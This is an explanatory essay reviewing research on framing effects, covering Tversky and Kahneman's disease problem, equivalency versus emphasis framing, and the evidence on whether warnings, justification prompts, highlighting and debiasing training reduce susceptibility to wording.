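# Training people to recognize framing versus requiring advisers to correct it

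## What is framing, and what would it mean to judge independently of it?

Framing is the way somebody words a set of facts, a question or a choice. A framing effect occurs when the wording changes what people choose or judge, even though the facts stay the same. Psychologists, economists and political scientists have studied these effects in medicine, negotiation, shopping and voting, mostly since the early 1980s. They matter in practice because people base many of their hardest decisions on a description from somebody else, such as a surgeon, a financial adviser or, increasingly, an AI system. One way to protect people is to teach them to notice the wording and resist it. Another is to make rules for whoever chooses the wording. Comparing the two first requires working out when it is a mistake to respond to wording, which is less obvious than it looks.

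### The disease problem and the framing gap

The psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman published the best-known demonstration of framing in 1981. Participants read that the United States is preparing for an unusual disease expected to kill 600 people, and that officials can adopt one of two programmes. Some participants read that under Programme A "200 people will be saved", while Programme B has a one-third probability of saving all 600 and a two-thirds probability of saving nobody. Others read that under the first programme "400 people will die", while the second has a one-third probability that nobody will die and a two-thirds probability that all 600 will. Since saving 200 of the 600 people means that 400 die, the two versions seem to describe the same pair of programmes. The two programmes also save the same number of people on average, because a one-third chance of saving 600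 people comes to 200 lives.

LeBoeuf and Shafir (2003), in *Deep Thoughts and Shallow Frames*, gave this problem to 234 Princeton undergraduates, each of whom saw only one wording. Of those who read about lives saved, 28% chose the risky programme. Of those who read about deaths, 68% did. (Some of the students also had to justify their choices; the percentages pool everybody.) The difference between the two shares is the framing gap:

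framing gap = share choosing an option under one wording − share choosing it under an equivalent wording

Here the gap is 68% − 28%, or 40 percentage points. In Tversky and Kahneman's original study, 28% of participants chose the gamble in the first wording and 78% in the second, a gap of 50 points. Other problems give smaller gaps. When LeBoeuf and Shafir asked students to choose between surgery and radiation for cancer, 27% preferred radiation after reading survival rates and 51% after reading death rates, a gap of 24 points.

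Tversky and Kahneman's own explanation is prospect theory, which holds that people value outcomes as gains or losses from a reference point, and that each further life or dollar counts for a little less than the one before. Kühberger (2023), in *A systematic review of risky-choice framing effects*, sets out how the choice follows. In the lives-saved wording, the reference point is that everyone dies, so the sure programme is worth v(200) and the gamble is worth one third of v(600), where v is the felt value of an outcome. If v is the square root, as a simple illustration, the sure programme scores about 14.1 and the gamble about 8.2, so people choose the sure programme. In the deaths wording, the reference point is that everyone lives. The 400 certain deaths then weigh −20 and a two-thirds chance of 600 deaths weighs about −16.3, so the gamble looks less bad. The choice reverses because the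 wording changes the reference point.

Wording can change people's choices without changing which option the majority prefers. In one version of the disease problem, the psychologist Takemura found that 54% chose the gamble under one wording and 81% under the other, but reported no framing effect because most people preferred the gamble both times. LeBoeuf and Shafir count this as a gap of 27 points, which seems right, since what matters is how many people the wording moved. If people are randomly assigned a wording, a gap of 40 points implies that at least roughly 40% of the group would have chosen differently under the other one. The share could be higher, since people who move in the unexpected direction cancel out some of the others. But the gap doesn't show which people would have chosen differently, or which of their two possible answers was better.

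### Equivalency and emphasis framing

Druckman's *The Implications of Framing Effects for Citizen Competence* (2001) divides framing effects into two types, and much of the later argument depends on this distinction.

Equivalency framing describes the same facts in different but logically equivalent ways. For example, a government can say that its economic programme will result in 95% employment or in 5% unemployment. Theorists use the term "description invariance" for the principle that people's preferences should be the same whichever description they are given. Someone who favours the programme when it is described as producing 95% employment but opposes it when it is described as producing 5% unemployment violates this principle. An observer can identify the inconsistency by logic alone, without having any opinion about the programme.

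Emphasis framing stresses some true considerations over others. Respondents tend to support more government spending on the poor when pollsters present it as a way to help poor people get ahead, and to oppose it when pollsters present it as something that will raise taxes. Both statements may be true, but neither implies the other, so a respondent can change her answer without contradicting herself. She may simply have thought of something she had forgotten. To call her answer a mistake, one would have to know what she would have said after weighing everything relevant, which depends on her values and the evidence.

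Some cases are hard to place in either of the two categories. Druckman describes an old survey question on whether the United States should let reporters from Communist countries come in and send news home. Agreement was 36% when the question was asked on its own and 73% when respondents had first answered whether a Communist country should let American reporters in. Druckman puts this closer to emphasis framing, because the earlier question brings in a norm of even-handedness, which is a substantive reason to agree. But the wording of the question was the same both times, so the shift could also be called a violation of invariance.

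Kühberger cites a count of 380 framing papers from 1997 to 2007, of which about 60% dealt with emphasis and about 20% with equivalency. Advisers presumably also use emphasis more, since a conversation offers many more chances to stress one thing over another than to swap 95% for 5%. So the clean test covers only a small part of what an adviser can do with words. The same caution applies to AI advisers, because most experiments with them measure persuasion, which is much closer to emphasis than to the disease problem.

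### When it is reasonable to respond to the wording

Even within that narrow set of cases, some psychologists deny that people who respond to the wording are making an error. They have three arguments, which do not all apply to the same cases.

The best-supported one concerns what a listener can infer from a speaker's choice of words. Sher and McKenzie (2006), in *Information Leakage from Logically Equivalent Frames*, point out that logically equivalent descriptions may not be what they call information equivalent. Frames are information equivalent only when a listener can infer nothing relevant to her choice from the speaker's choice of frame. Speakers rarely choose at random. For example, people are more likely to call a measuring cup filled to the halfway line "half empty" if it was full a moment ago, so the phrase is a clue about the cup's history. In another of their experiments, participants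 read about a research team that was either very impressive or very unimpressive, and then described its record to a manager. The team's numbers of successes and failures were the same either way, but participants were more likely to report the number of successes when the team was strong. A manager who hears about successes and gives the team a bigger budget is therefore inferring the speaker's opinion correctly.

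In their reference entry *Framing Effects*, Sher and McKenzie object that researchers tend to treat a frame as if the experimenter had surgically implanted it in the subject's brain. Experimenters assign the wording at random, so there is nothing to infer from it. But a doctor outside the laboratory may well choose to say "15% of patients die" because that rate is worse than usual.

If this account is right, people should pay less attention to the wording when they have less reason to trust the speaker. Ghasemi, Harris and Newell (2025), in *From preference shifts to information leaks*, tested this prediction in six preregistered experiments with 1,211 participants. They varied whether the speaker was cooperating or competing with the listener, and in some versions they restricted the speaker's freedom to choose the wording. Competition consistently reduced the framing effect, whether each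 participant saw one wording or both, but restricting the speaker's freedom reduced it only occasionally. So people seem to track whose side the speaker is on, but they are much worse at noticing when the speaker couldn't freely choose the words.

The sentence "Girls are just as good as boys at math" asserts equality but treats boys as the standard. *How syntax promotes stereotypes* (Holmes, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reports two experiments on such sentences, with 1,593 participants in all. In the first, participants read a report on equal achievement that consistently named either girls or boys first. They then said which group was naturally more skilled and pointed out the passage that had influenced them most. Among those who did not mention the sentences comparing the groups, 77% picked boys under one ordering and 35% under the other, a gap of 42 points. Among those who did mention them,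 the gap was 22 points. This suggests that teaching people to notice wording could help, but nobody assigned participants to notice, so those who did may have differed in other ways. And in the second experiment, where the report compared groups with no stereotype attached (such as people from Montana and Wyoming), noticing made no such difference. The participants who were best at working out implied meanings were also more likely to go along with the implication. People seem to discount a frame when they notice it and also have some reason to think it misleading.

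Current evidence does not show that such inferences explain the disease problem, as McKenzie, Sher and colleagues (2025) acknowledge in *When and why framing effects are neither errors nor mistakes*. Each version of the problem describes both programmes in the same terms, either lives saved or deaths. An explanation based on inference would have to show why a speaker who talks about lives saved is hinting that the sure programme is better than the gamble, and nobody has established that.

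The second argument is about how people read the numbers. Mandel (2015), in *Communicating numeric quantities in context*, notes that the description of the sure programme covers 200 people and leaves out the other 400, and that in ordinary speech "200" often means "at least 200". He gave people a version of the problem set in a war-torn region and then asked how they had read the number. Sixty-four per cent had read it as "at least", 30% as "exactly" and 6% as "at most". For people who read it as "at least", the two wordings describe different outcomes. Saving at least 200 people is better than losing at least 400, so it makes sense for them to prefer the sure option only in the first case. The framing effect appeared among these people but not among those who had read the number as exact. When Mandel completed the sentence, so that 200 people would be saved and 400 would not, the "at least"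 readings fell to 24% and the wording no longer affected choices.

This challenge to the most famous result in the field has not held up well. Simmons and Nelson (2013), in *Exactly*, repeated the experiment in which Mandel had added the word "exactly" to the options, using about 98 people per condition against his 38. They still found a strong framing effect. They also quote a colleague who uses "exactly" in his classroom version every year. Over two years and 250 students, 63% chose to save 200 lives for sure, and only 25% chose to let 400 people die for sure. Mandel published a reply disputing how conclusive the replication is.

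Spelling out both outcomes of both options at first seemed a more reliable way to remove the framing effect than adding a word, since many researchers had reported that the effect then vanished. But a 2024 experiment by DeKay and Dou found an effect even with full descriptions, though only 97 participants had seen that version. In *Risky-choice framing effects persist when option descriptions are matched and complete*, DeKay (2026) repeated the work with 1,697 American adults, putting extra people into the full-description conditions and varying which option came first, and the effect persisted. So ambiguous numbers probably account for only part of the gap in the disease problem.

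The third argument would apply even if every description were complete. Description invariance assumes that a rational person always has a definite ranking of the options, which McKenzie and colleagues think is asking too much. Someone may value a hat at somewhere between $10 and $20 without having an exact price in mind, or feel torn between two duties without having a principle for settling the conflict. If a person has no settled preference between two options, she can pick one today and the other tomorrow without choosing wrongly either time. Kühberger cites an example from the philosopher José Luis Bermúdez. Agamemnon, in Greek tragedy, can see the killing of his daughter as obedience to a goddess or as murder, and may reasonably judge it differently under each description while knowing that it is one act. Kühberger doubts that this reasoning extends to simple cases such as a 70% chance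 of success versus a 30% chance of failure, and that limit seems reasonable.

Kahneman believed that people who are swayed by a frame wish they had not been. The data give this only limited support. In two 1993 experiments by the psychologist Deborah Frisch, 69% and 47% of the participants who had shown the effect on the disease problem agreed afterwards that both versions deserved the same answer. In one of several unpublished experiments, McKenzie and colleagues asked participants whether a patient should let herself be influenced by whether her doctor says that a treatment cures 80% of patients or that 20% remain sick. A pie chart showed them that the two statements were equivalent. Just over half thought being influenced was in the patient's interest, and reading arguments on either side made no significant difference.

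So there is no single correct frame. "Two hundred saved" and "400 dead" are both true, and neither distorts the other. Stating both comes closest to neutral, but on DeKay's evidence it does not remove the framing effect entirely, and the patient loses whatever they could have learned from the doctor's choice of words. A framing gap therefore shows that the wording made a difference, but more work is needed to show that it did harm.

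Even if the third argument is right, framing should not be presumed harmless. If a patient has no settled preference between surgery and radiation, her choice may be rational under either wording, but it is not independent, because whoever chose the wording has in effect chosen the treatment. Defenders of framing effects are mostly answering the charge that people are irrational. One can accept nearly everything they say about rationality and still want protection from an adviser with an interest in the outcome.

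### Two ways of protecting people

In the earlier problem of a patient choosing between surgery and radiation, preferences shifted by 24 points depending on whether outcomes were given as survival or death rates.

User-side training means anything that changes how the patient approaches the decision, such as a warning, a lesson, a request that she justify her choice, or practice with feedback. Suppose she spends twenty minutes before the consultation learning to restate percentages in the opposite terms. When the surgeon says that 90% of patients survive the operation, she tells herself that 10 in 100 die, restates the figure for radiation the same way, and only then compares the two treatments.

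Adviser-side rules govern how an adviser words, balances or discloses the framing. Suppose the hospital requires the surgeon to give survival and death rates for both treatments, side by side and over the same period. The patient then doesn't have to notice a frame, even if she has had no training in recognizing one.

Training can help a patient anywhere, including at a clinic with no rules about framing, but only if she remembers to use it. A rule requiring surgeons to give both numbers covers every patient in the hospital, including those who would never take a lesson, but it doesn't apply elsewhere. It also leaves the surgeon free to frame by emphasis unless another rule addresses that, and such a rule is far harder to write.

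The behavioural policy terms "nudge" and "boost" do not match this division exactly. A nudge is a change in how options are presented that steers choice without removing any option. A hospital that quotes only survival rates because it wants more patients to accept surgery is nudging them. A boost is an intervention that builds a skill the person can use at will, such as the lesson in turning percentages around. A bare warning ("beware of how doctors present numbers") belongs to user-side training but is hardly a boost, since it teaches no skill. The both-numbers rule applies to the adviser, and it also nudges patients only if the format it prescribes pulls them towards one treatment.

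Nudges and boosts can also work against each other. A nudge by wording depends on people responding to wording, so the better the training works, the less effect such a nudge has, even when it serves the patient's health. Advocates of nudging, under the label libertarian paternalism, have cited framing experiments as proof that people need steering. *On the Supposed Evidence for Libertarian Paternalism*, a 2015 article, disputes this evidence and objects to judging answers to the disease problem by logical norms alone. The objection has some merit, given the difficulty of deciding what counts as an error. It weakens the case for boosts less, because a person can always choose not to use a skill.

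### Four measures of independent judgment

Independent judgment is judgment that follows the person's own values and reasons. It cannot mean judgment free of all influence, because then good teaching would undermine it. No single experiment measures all of it, so it helps to split it into four things that researchers can measure.

*Frame consistency* is the extent to which someone gives the same answer to equivalent descriptions. Researchers measure it across groups, using the framing gap, or within one person, by showing her both wordings some time apart. It is the easiest of the four to measure, which is why it dominates the literature. Some psychologists use similar words in the opposite sense. *Cognitive Style and Frame Susceptibility in Decision-Making* (2018), for example, calls a choice "frame-consistent" when it goes along with the frame.

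*Fit with own values* is whether a choice matches what the person cares about. Researchers can ask patients how much they mind side effects or an earlier death, then check whether their treatment choices follow from the answers. A trial on blood-pressure treatment used fit with values as an outcome. This criterion is closest to what most people mean by deciding for oneself, but it is also the hardest to determine. Druckman lists several definitions of manipulating a citizen, including that the citizen acts against her own interests or holds a preference she would not hold with the best available information. He observes that all of them require knowing what she would have preferred under other, often ill-defined conditions. The values she reports may also depend on wording.

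*Discernment* is resisting slanted advice while still learning from sound advice. The experiments by Ghasemi and colleagues come close to measuring it, since participants who discount a competitor's wording but keep listening to a collaborator's are doing roughly this. A proper test needs both kinds of adviser in the same experiment, because if all the advisers are slanted, a participant who ignores everyone gets a perfect score.

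*Unaided ability* is how well a person judges once the adviser or corrective tool is gone. It matters most when that protection replaces her own thinking.

People can give consistent answers to two versions of a problem even when the wording of the first version influenced their choice. In LeBoeuf and Shafir's second experiment, 292 students answered both versions of the disease problem about 50 minutes apart. The students were also scored on need for cognition, a questionnaire measure of how much a person enjoys effortful thinking. Of the high scorers, 79% gave consistent answers, against 65% of the low scorers. But among students who first saw the version about lives saved, 25% chose the gamble, compared with 57% of those who first saw the version about deaths, and this 32-point gap was about as large for high scorers as for low scorers. The high scorers were more consistent because they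 recognised the problem the second time and kept their first answer.

In the same data, the size of the framing effect depends on how it is measured. Overall, 28% of the students switched answers between the two versions, three quarters of them in the direction the wording would predict. So about 21% switched one way and 7% the other, a net gap of about 14 points, compared with 32 points in the same students' first answers. A training programme evaluated by showing participants both wordings can therefore look more than twice as good as it is, simply because participants remember what they said.

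An intervention can also make people consistent across frames without helping them choose by their own values. If a course taught everyone to take the sure option in any problem like the disease problem, the framing gap would drop to zero and frame consistency would be perfect. But anyone who cared most about the chance of saving everybody would then choose against her own values every time.

A more realistic case involves an honest doctor and two new treatments, each with a 15% death rate. The first is worse than the standard treatment, under which 10% die, so the doctor says "15% die". The second is better than its standard treatment, under which 25% die, so she says "85% survive". An untrained patient who follows the doctor's tone hesitates over the first treatment, accepts the second, and is right both times. If the patient takes a course on framing, she rewrites both remarks as "85 in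 100 live and 15 in 100 die", sees no difference, and treats them alike. She is more consistent but less able to tell which treatment is an improvement, and she will get one of the two decisions wrong unless the course also taught her to ask how many patients die under the standard treatment. But if the doctor had a financial stake in the first treatment and therefore said "85% survive", the same course would protect the patient from being swayed by that wording.

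## Does a warning, or a request to justify the choice, stop people from being framed?

The simplest training for people making a choice takes a minute or less. Someone asks the person to give a reason for her choice, tells her to think carefully, or points out which words may be influencing her, and she decides in the same sitting. If prompts like these worked, a hospital could print one at the top of its consent forms and would need neither courses for patients nor rules for surgeons.

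The case for warnings and requests to justify a choice rests on an idea that LeBoeuf and Shafir call "more thought less framing". On this view, people go along with a wording because they read quickly. If they thought harder, they would notice other ways to describe the problem, and their choice would depend less on the one in front of them. On the rival view, frames are like visual illusions. A vertical line looks longer than a horizontal line of the same length, however long you stare at it. Similarly, someone who reads that 200 of 600 people will be saved may have no neutral way to picture the outcome, so any extra thinking will start from lives saved.

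By 2003 many researchers treated the first view as established. LeBoeuf and Shafir noticed that it rested on a few experiments with conflicting results, each using only one or two kinds of problem, so they ran a larger experiment.

### Asking for reasons

They gave 365 Princeton undergraduates packets of framing problems, drawn from a set of seven, and each student saw only one wording of any problem. Half the students were asked to name the option they preferred on every problem and briefly explain why, while the others just ticked an option. All the students also filled in the need for cognition questionnaire, so the experiment covered both people who think hard because they are asked to and people who are inclined to do so.

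The packets included the disease problem and the choice between surgery and radiation. Another problem offered $400 for sure or an even chance of $300 or $500, and students were told they had started with a sum that made these amounts look like either gains or losses. The share choosing the gamble was 28% when the amounts looked like gains and 57% when they looked like losses. In a problem about a theatre trip, 83% would still buy a $20 ticket after losing a $20 bill, but only 63% would buy a replacement after losing a $20 ticket. The remaining problems concerned a pay cut, a tax rule and an election. LeBoeuf and Shafir concede that the theatre and election problems change slightly more than the description. All seven problems produced a framing effect, and the gap between frames ranged from 18 to 40 percentage points in the five that asked for a choice.

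Neither justifying a choice nor having a high need for cognition reliably shrank these effects. LeBoeuf and Shafir ran 21 statistical tests of whether justification or need for cognition changed the influence of the wording. One passed the usual 5% threshold, about as many as chance alone would produce, and it went in the wrong direction. On the surgery problem, students who wrote out their reasons showed a strong framing effect, while those who only ticked an option showed no reliable one. The share of a student's answers that went along with the wording averaged 0.63, where 0.50 would mean no influence, and its correlation with need for cognition was 0.02.

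The experiment could have missed a modest benefit, because only 234 students answered the disease problem. If they split evenly into four groups, the margin of error on any change in the gap is roughly 23 points either way, so justification could have cut the 40-point gap by a third undetected. But a large benefit should have appeared in at least some of the seven problems, and the only reliable change was for the worse.

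LeBoeuf and Shafir review several earlier experiments that had found a benefit. In 1991 Miller and Fagley reported that wording affected choices only among people who gave no rationale. But across their several problems, they found framing effects in two when people gave no reasons and in a different one when people did. In a number of the others, wording made no difference to either group. It is hard to show that a prompt removes an effect that is mostly absent without it.

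Sieck and Yates (1997) did find a smaller effect on the disease problem among people who justified their choice. However, these people had first spent 50 minutes thinking about the problem, and a gap of 18 points still remained. Sieck and Yates did not report whether that gap was statistically reliable. In 50 minutes, someone has time to consider the problem from several sides or to forget how it was worded, but someone filling in a line on a form does not.

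In Takemura's 1994 study, people who gave reasons for their choices showed no framing effect. But in his 1993 study, people who justified their choices still showed the 27-point gap mentioned in the previous section. Two other teams asked every participant for reasons and also found framing effects, but they had no comparison group, so they could not tell whether giving reasons had reduced the effects.

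Asking people for reasons may help so little because the wording has already influenced which reasons they think of. In *Risky choice frames shift the structure and emotional valence of internal arguments*, Wall, Crookes and colleagues (2020) studied the arguments people list when they face the disease problem. People who read about gains listed arguments for the sure option earlier and more often than people who read about losses, and this difference statistically accounted for the difference in their choices. The study draws on query theory, which holds that people form a preference by calling up arguments one after another, with the early ones crowding out the later ones. If that is right, someone who writes "Programme A definitely saves 200 people" is honestly reporting a reason that the frame brought to mind.

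Asking people to argue against their first leaning might work better. *Framing effect debiasing in medical decision making* (2008) tested something close to this. Its 102 young adults read hypothetical medical cases and had to list the advantages and disadvantages of each treatment before choosing. Kühberger counts the experiment among those in which forced deliberation made the framing effect smaller. The order of the steps may also matter. LeBoeuf and Shafir's students could pick an option and then look for a reason, whereas people who write out both sides first have to find something good about the treatment they would have rejected. That could explain why the two experiments disagree, but none of these studies compared the two requests directly, and 102 people is a small sample.

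### Telling people to think like a scientist

Other researchers have told people how to think. The clearest success is Thomas and Millar (2011), *Reducing the framing effect in older and younger adults*, which used imaginary gambles for money. In one, the participant has received $150 and can either take another $270 for sure or accept a 90% chance of another $300. In another, she has received $450 and can either lose $30 for sure or accept a 10% chance of losing $300. In total, both offer a choice between $420 for sure and a gamble with a 90% chance of $450 and a 10% chance of $150.

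In their first experiment, 120 older adults (aged 74 on average) and 120 students made such choices and did another task after every four. Some worked out sums such as 20% of $200, using numbers from the gambles. Others recalled how much money they had started with in the last four gambles. In the second experiment, 136 older and 136 younger adults made 48 choices. They were told once, at the start, either to think like a scientist, using logic, or to think like a gambler, using gut feelings. The table gives each group's framing gap, which is the share of gambles accepted when the problem was worded as losses minus the share accepted when it was worded as gains.

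| What participants did | Gap among younger adults | Gap among older adults |
|---|---|---|
| Recalled their starting sums | 10 points | 30 points |
| Worked out percentages | 2 points | 3 points |
| Thought like a gambler | 9 points | 14 points |
| Thought like a scientist | 0 points | −1 point |

One sentence at the start of a session seemed to protect people, including those in their seventies, from framing in all 48 decisions. Thomas and Millar also cite an earlier study in which older adults who gave a rationale before deciding showed a smaller framing effect.

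The main reason to be careful with this result is that neither experiment had a group that simply made the choices. People told to think like scientists did better than people told to trust their gut, but the first instruction could have reduced framing, the second could have increased it, or both. Thomas and Millar raise a similar worry about the memory task, which may have used up attention that people needed for the gambles.

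Other evidence suggests that hasty thinking does increase framing. In *Time to Pay Attention?*, 45 participants chose between sure amounts and gambles. The framing gap was 12 points when they had unlimited time and 30 points when they had one second. All of the increase came from choices described as gains, where the time limit cut the share of gambles accepted from 52% to 34%. For choices described as losses, the share was 64% either way. Removing time pressure therefore reduced the effect but did not eliminate it.

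*Framing, Fast and Slow*, a research poster by Lawson, Larrick and colleagues, reports an experiment that included the missing comparison group. The researchers gave 1,846 people both wordings of twelve problems, of six types, over two sessions at least a day apart. They pushed some participants to decide fast and others to decide slowly, and left the rest alone. When the two wordings came on different days, the slow group answered more consistently than the fast group, but neither differed reliably from the people left alone. The poster's subtitle claims that deliberative thinking increases consistency, but the experiment showed this only in comparison with people who were rushing. Similarly, *Comparing fast thinking and slow thinking* (Lawson, Larrick and Soll, 2020) reports that a prompt to think slowly had only a limited benefit over no prompt. That study tested 1,706 people on other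 errors, such as base-rate neglect, the habit of ignoring how common something is when judging how likely it is.

Another reason for caution is that Thomas and Millar's participants saw dozens of gambles in both wordings within one session, so they had many chances to notice that the gain and loss wordings were equivalent. A patient who has one conversation with one surgeon doesn't get those chances. Finally, problems about money are unusually easy to restate, because everyone who adds up the dollar amounts gets the same neutral description. When one politician calls a programme help for the poor and another calls it a tax rise, arithmetic can't convert one description into the other.

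### Nothing signals that another wording exists

LeBoeuf and Shafir offer an explanation for most of this pattern that builds on an observation by Tversky and Kahneman. People generally follow rules such as "give the same answer to the same question" when they can see that the rule applies. Someone who reads only that 200 people will be saved has no second answer to compare with her first, so she will not detect an inconsistency however carefully she thinks.

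This fits their second experiment, in which students high in need for cognition, meaning those who enjoy effortful thinking, recognised the disease problem when they saw it again but were no better at resisting its wording the first time. The same students also answered both wordings of the election problem, which differ in which of two candidates represents the status quo. On first answers, 63% voted for a candidate presented as the status quo and 47% for the same candidate presented as the challenger. Here too, need for cognition made no reliable difference to the gap, but 52% of the students high in it gave consistent answers to both problems, against 33% of the rest.

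If people choose consistently because they recognize the two wordings as the same problem, their consistency should fade as they forget the first wording. Levin and colleagues (2002) separated the wordings by a week and found that need for cognition no longer predicted who would be consistent. Recognition would also explain why, in several studies LeBoeuf and Shafir cite, experts were as susceptible as novices and paying people did not reduce the effect, since experience and money may make people try harder but do not show them the other wording.

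One possible remedy is to show people both wordings. Lawson and colleagues put both versions on the same page in one half of their experiment, and answers became more consistent. But this seems to be mostly because people stuck to whatever they read first. When the researchers varied the order in a separate study, people who saw the gains version first tended to choose the sure option under both wordings, so the first wording still influenced both answers. LeBoeuf and Shafir compare the situation to the Necker cube, a line drawing of a cube that people can see from above or from below but never from both at once, even when they know that both readings exist.

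The same explanation helps in reading a large comparison of prompts that might otherwise look like strong evidence for asking people to justify themselves. Isler, Yilmaz and Dogruyol (2020), in *Activating reflective thinking with decision justification and debiasing training*, randomly assigned 1,748 people in the UK to one of five techniques or to one of two control groups. The techniques were:

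- thinking for at least 20 seconds before each answer;
- writing about a time when careful reasoning had paid off;
- justifying each answer in a sentence or more;
- a short lesson on three common biases, with feedback on practice questions;
- the lesson and the justifications together.

The lesson, the justifications, and the two combined had a moderate effect, raising scores by 0.40 to 0.54 standard deviations, depending on the technique and the control group. Combining them was no better than using either alone. Waiting and remembering had no measurable effect, but this was not a fair test of either, because about 45% of the people asked to wait failed to do so at least once, and 21% of those who had to write about a memory dropped out.

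But Isler and colleagues measured performance on a reasoning test, not framing. One of the four questions asks what place you are in if you are running a race and pass the person in second place. Many people say first, but the answer is second. Someone who has to write down her reasoning has a good chance of noticing that one runner is still ahead of her, because the question contains everything she needs. Someone who justifies her choice in the disease problem can check it just as carefully and find no mistake, because "I would rather save 200 people for certain" contains none. So asking people to justify their answers can help them catch mistakes and still do nothing to stop them from being framed.

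A person could do without the cue if she came up with the other wording herself. Some people may do this, since in Lawson and colleagues' data, those who scored higher on tests of numeracy and reflective reasoning were more consistent even when they saw the two wordings on different days. In Levin's study, by contrast, a week's gap between the wordings removed any advantage for people who enjoy thinking. Perhaps turning "90% survive" into "10% die" takes a skill that people who enjoy thinking don't necessarily have. These are correlations, though, and numerate people may differ from others in many ways.

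### Pointing to the words

Another way to supply the missing cue is to mark the wording itself. Baumer, Polletta and colleagues tried this on an emphasis frame in *A Simple Intervention to Reduce Framing Effects* (2015). Earlier research had found that American Republicans were less likely to believe in "global warming" than in "climate change". The phrases are not equivalent, since global warming means a rise in average temperature and climate change covers a wider set of events. Baumer and colleagues recruited people online and analysed the answers of 248 who called themselves liberal or conservative. Each person read one of the two phrases and rated on a seven-point scale whether it was happening.

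Half of the participants first read a short explanation of what frames are, including that catchphrases and metaphors can carry them, and then saw the key phrases in the question highlighted. The explanation said that the highlighted words might indicate different framings, but nobody told these participants that others were reading a different phrase. In the group without highlighting, 43% of conservatives believed in global warming and 63% in climate change, and conservatives' average rating for global warming was 3.82. With highlighting, their average ratings for the two phrases were almost identical, at 5.31 for global warming and 5.36 for climate change.

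Extra effort probably doesn't explain the change, since people who saw the highlighting didn't take reliably longer to answer. Baumer and colleagues think that marking the phrase let people see it as one of several ways of talking. They compare this to a well-known finding that people interviewed on rainy days rated their whole lives as less happy than people interviewed on sunny days. The difference disappeared when the interviewer drew attention to the weather, presumably because people could then blame the rain for how they felt. According to the same research, pointing out an influence helps only if people regard it as unwanted, and those who take it for their own spontaneous reaction may go on following it. For example, someone alarmed to read that 400 people will die may well regard the alarm as her own reaction.

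The climate result is encouraging but uncertain. Only 69 of the 248 people were conservatives, about 17 in each of the four groups, and the rise in their belief in global warming was barely statistically significant. The highlighting may also have done more than cancel the frame. Conservatives who saw it gave the government more responsibility for dealing with the problem, whichever phrase they read. If it had only removed the effect of the wording, they might equally have settled on the lower level of belief, which Baumer and colleagues had considered a possible outcome. The introductory text described frames as defining problems and suggesting remedies, which may have nudged people towards seeing a problem in need of a remedy.

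The smaller gap also doesn't by itself show better judgment, because this is an emphasis frame and different answers to the two questions need not contradict each other. To know whether the highlighting brought people closer to their own views, the researchers would have needed to measure those views separately from the framed questions. They recorded political ideology, which reveals little about what a particular person would conclude after thinking it over.

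Because Baumer and colleagues had highlighted the phrases that mattered, participants also didn't have to find the frame themselves, which is the hardest part. Nobody marks the phrases for a patient listening to her surgeon. She could follow a general warning to watch out for loaded language and still miss the frame, because "nine out of ten patients survive" doesn't sound loaded.

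## Does longer training last, and does it carry over to new cases?

Spotting a loaded phrase without help is a skill that people usually learn through lessons and practice rather than from a line at the top of a form. Longer training programmes, which last from half an hour to a semester, try to teach such skills.

Longer training is worth the time only if its effects last and carry over to new cases. Retention is how much of a training effect remains weeks or months later. Transfer is whether the effect extends to problems unlike those people practised. A patient who learns in January to turn survival rates into death rates needs retention to do it when she sees the surgeon in June, and she needs transfer to recognize framing if he talks about how soon his other patients went back to work instead of giving rates.

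Researchers have mostly tested these programmes on other errors of judgment, and only a few studies have tried them on framing.

### What a full programme contains

In 1982, when early attempts to train people out of their biases had met with little success, the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff proposed four things that a trainer can do:

- warn people that the bias exists;
- teach them its direction, meaning which way it pushes their answers;
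- give them feedback on their own answers;
- coach them, with longer feedback and strategies for doing better.

A warning about framing would tell people that wording affects their choices. Explaining the direction of the effect would mean adding that talk of lives saved pulls people towards the sure option and talk of deaths pulls them towards the gamble. For feedback, a trainer could show someone that she had chosen differently under two equivalent wordings. In coaching, she would restate one description after another until she did it without a reminder. A printed prompt can include the warning and perhaps the direction, but it can't provide feedback or coaching.

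Morewedge, Yoon and colleagues (2015), in *Debiasing Decisions*, tested a computer game that uses all four. The Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity, which funds research for the US intelligence agencies, paid for the work and chose six biases that affect intelligence analysts. In the first of two games, the player searches for a missing neighbour and clears her of a crime. The game has three levels, and each runs in the same order:

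1. The player makes decisions on limited evidence, such as how to test a suspicion, in situations that tend to bring out the biases.
2. When the level ends, experts explain each bias and give examples of people falling for it.
3. The player rates how biased she thinks she was, and then sees how biased her decisions really were.
4. She learns strategies, such as looking for evidence against her own theory, and answers practice questions with immediate feedback.

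The comparison was a half-hour video on the same biases, with definitions, acted examples and strategies but no practice or feedback. The game took about an hour.

### What remained two or three months later

The first experiment covered confirmation bias (favouring evidence for what one already believes), the fundamental attribution error (blaming someone's character for behaviour that circumstances explain) and the bias blind spot (thinking oneself less biased than others). The second used a new game and video on anchoring (leaning too heavily on the first number one sees), representativeness (judging how likely something is by how typical it looks) and social projection (assuming that others think and feel as one does). Morewedge and colleagues randomly assigned people to play the game or watch the video. They tested them just before and just after the training, then online 8 weeks later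 in the first experiment and 12 weeks later in the second. In the first experiment, 196 of the 243 people who finished the laboratory session completed the follow-up, as did 192 of 238 in the second.

| Training | Fall in bias just after | Fall in bias at follow-up |
|---|---|---|
| Game, first experiment (8 weeks) | 46% | 35% |
| Video, first experiment (8 weeks) | 19% | 20% |
| Game, second experiment (12 weeks) | 32% | 24% |
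| Video, second experiment (12 weeks) | 26% | 19% |

The games therefore kept about three quarters of their initial effect, far more than the early research suggested. The training also carried over a little to kinds of question it hadn't taught. The first game covered three of the six kinds of confirmation-bias question in the test, and eight weeks later players had also improved on the other three.

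Morewedge and colleagues also tested whether people could recognise the biases and tell them apart. Immediately after the first experiment's training, the video group scored 69 out of 100 on this test and the game group scored 59, although the game group's own judgments were less biased. Recognising a bias and resisting it are therefore partly separate abilities, so a course that taught patients to define framing could raise their quiz scores without changing how they choose.

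Framing was not one of the six biases, and there is some reason to doubt that the results would carry over to it. People testing a hunch generally know they have one, so they can look for evidence against it, but people rarely notice when what they are reading has been framed.

Neither experiment had an untrained group, either. The percentages in the table compare people with their own earlier scores, so some of the improvement may come from taking similar tests three times. *Retention and Transfer of Cognitive Bias Mitigation Interventions* (Korteling, Gerritsma and Toet, 2021) describes an experiment by Rhodes and colleagues that checked this by showing some people a video unrelated to bias. Eight weeks later, those people were less biased than they had been right after watching it, but they improved less than people who played the games. Practice at the test therefore probably accounts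 for part of the improvement but not all of it.

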